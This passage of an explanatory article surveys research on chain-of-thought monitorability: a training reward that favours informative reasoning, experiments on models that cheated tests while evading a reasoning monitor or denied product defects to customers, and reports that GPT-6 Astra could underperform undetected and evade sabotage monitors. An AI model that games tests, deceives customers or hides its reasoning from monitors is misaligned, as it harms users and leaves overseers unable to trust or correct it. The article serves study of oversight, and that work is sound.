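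For each prompt, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $c_1,\dots,c_n$, each with an output. The reward for chain $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid q,c_i)-\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid q,c_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose there are four chains, and an output has probability 0.9 after its own chain but 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the bracket equals log 3, or about 1.1. If the output were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help anyone predict it. The method caps the reward for the most informative quarter of chains, so training concentrates on the rest.

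A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage this, a constraint penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought.

The most direct experiment started with a small Qwen model that had learned to pass a programming problem's visible tests while evading a monitor of its reasoning. Hidden tests showed whether its programs worked.

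| | Programs that cheated | Programs that really worked | Cheating the monitor caught | Other programs it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| New training without the constraint | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| New training with the constraint | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Without the constraint, about two-thirds of the programs neither cheated nor worked. The constraint improved the balance, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

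The new training reduced cheating even though its reward did not measure cheating. Anwar and colleagues found that the model mainly learned to write chains of thought after which its earlier version would already have written correct code. They call this replacement. In what they call revelation, the model keeps its behavior and becomes more open about it. Yan and Hewitt's method aims for revelation, which helps developers find a problem but does not fix it.

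Another model had learned to deny product defects to customers, then read invented documents about a monitor that would check its reasoning for plans to do this. When a product had a defect, the model denied it 55.6% of the time, and the monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. The new training lowered the denial rate to 24.5% and raised the share caught to 93.1%.

The third model had lost detail because its developers rewarded short reasoning. On difficult science questions, further training recovered 56% of the average monitorability it had lost, as judged by another language model, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

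Anwar and colleagues created all three problems deliberately and say it is still unknown whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger models. They did not test models like Yan and Hewitt's, whose reasoning became misleading under a flawed reward alone. The measure can also miss hidden information. The lists in the loan experiment predicted the decisions very well, so they could have scored highly even with nationality hidden in their tone. The constraint discourages new codes but would tend to preserve one the model already uses.

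### What laboratories do in practice

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models. In 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally broken this rule while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, because automated graders had access to the reasoning when they scored the work. OpenAI's analysis found no sign that this had damaged monitorability. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis.

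Anthropic had also repeatedly trained against its models' chains of thought by accident, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood noted that protecting the chains of thought had not been a top priority because Anthropic did not rely much on reading them for the claims in its risk report. These accidents show that enforcing a rule against grading the reasoning requires technical checks, such as the new automated system OpenAI used to find its own lapses.

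Before its latest models, OpenAI had fairly reassuring evidence about training on outcomes. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, it reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Models that thought for longer were usually easier to monitor. But this was an average over many tasks. On some tasks that required little reasoning, chains of thought became shorter during training and monitorability fell, which fits Yan and Hewitt's results.

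OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

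These were mostly tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection. However, the system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. If those flags depended partly on the models' written reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra wrote less.

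Outcome training may not be the cause. Press reports say that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers of the network several times so that a model can do more computation before it writes each word. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the design so far that nobody could read the reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

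Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports two of the guidelines: automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, and training should avoid rewarding reward hacks. Taken literally, the first would rule out DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language. It would also prevent the mistake that Baker and colleagues warned about, but not feedback spillover, which arises when graders see only outputs. The second guideline addresses the flawed rewards in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, if developers can find the flaws.

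*How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes an OpenAI monitoring system that first uses activation probes to check a model's internal numbers for warning signs, then has other models review that model's work. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that OpenAI evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment.

Under an agreement described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo Research, an outside evaluation organization, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, and whether the reasoning behind any subversion could be detected. Apollo plans to publish its findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.
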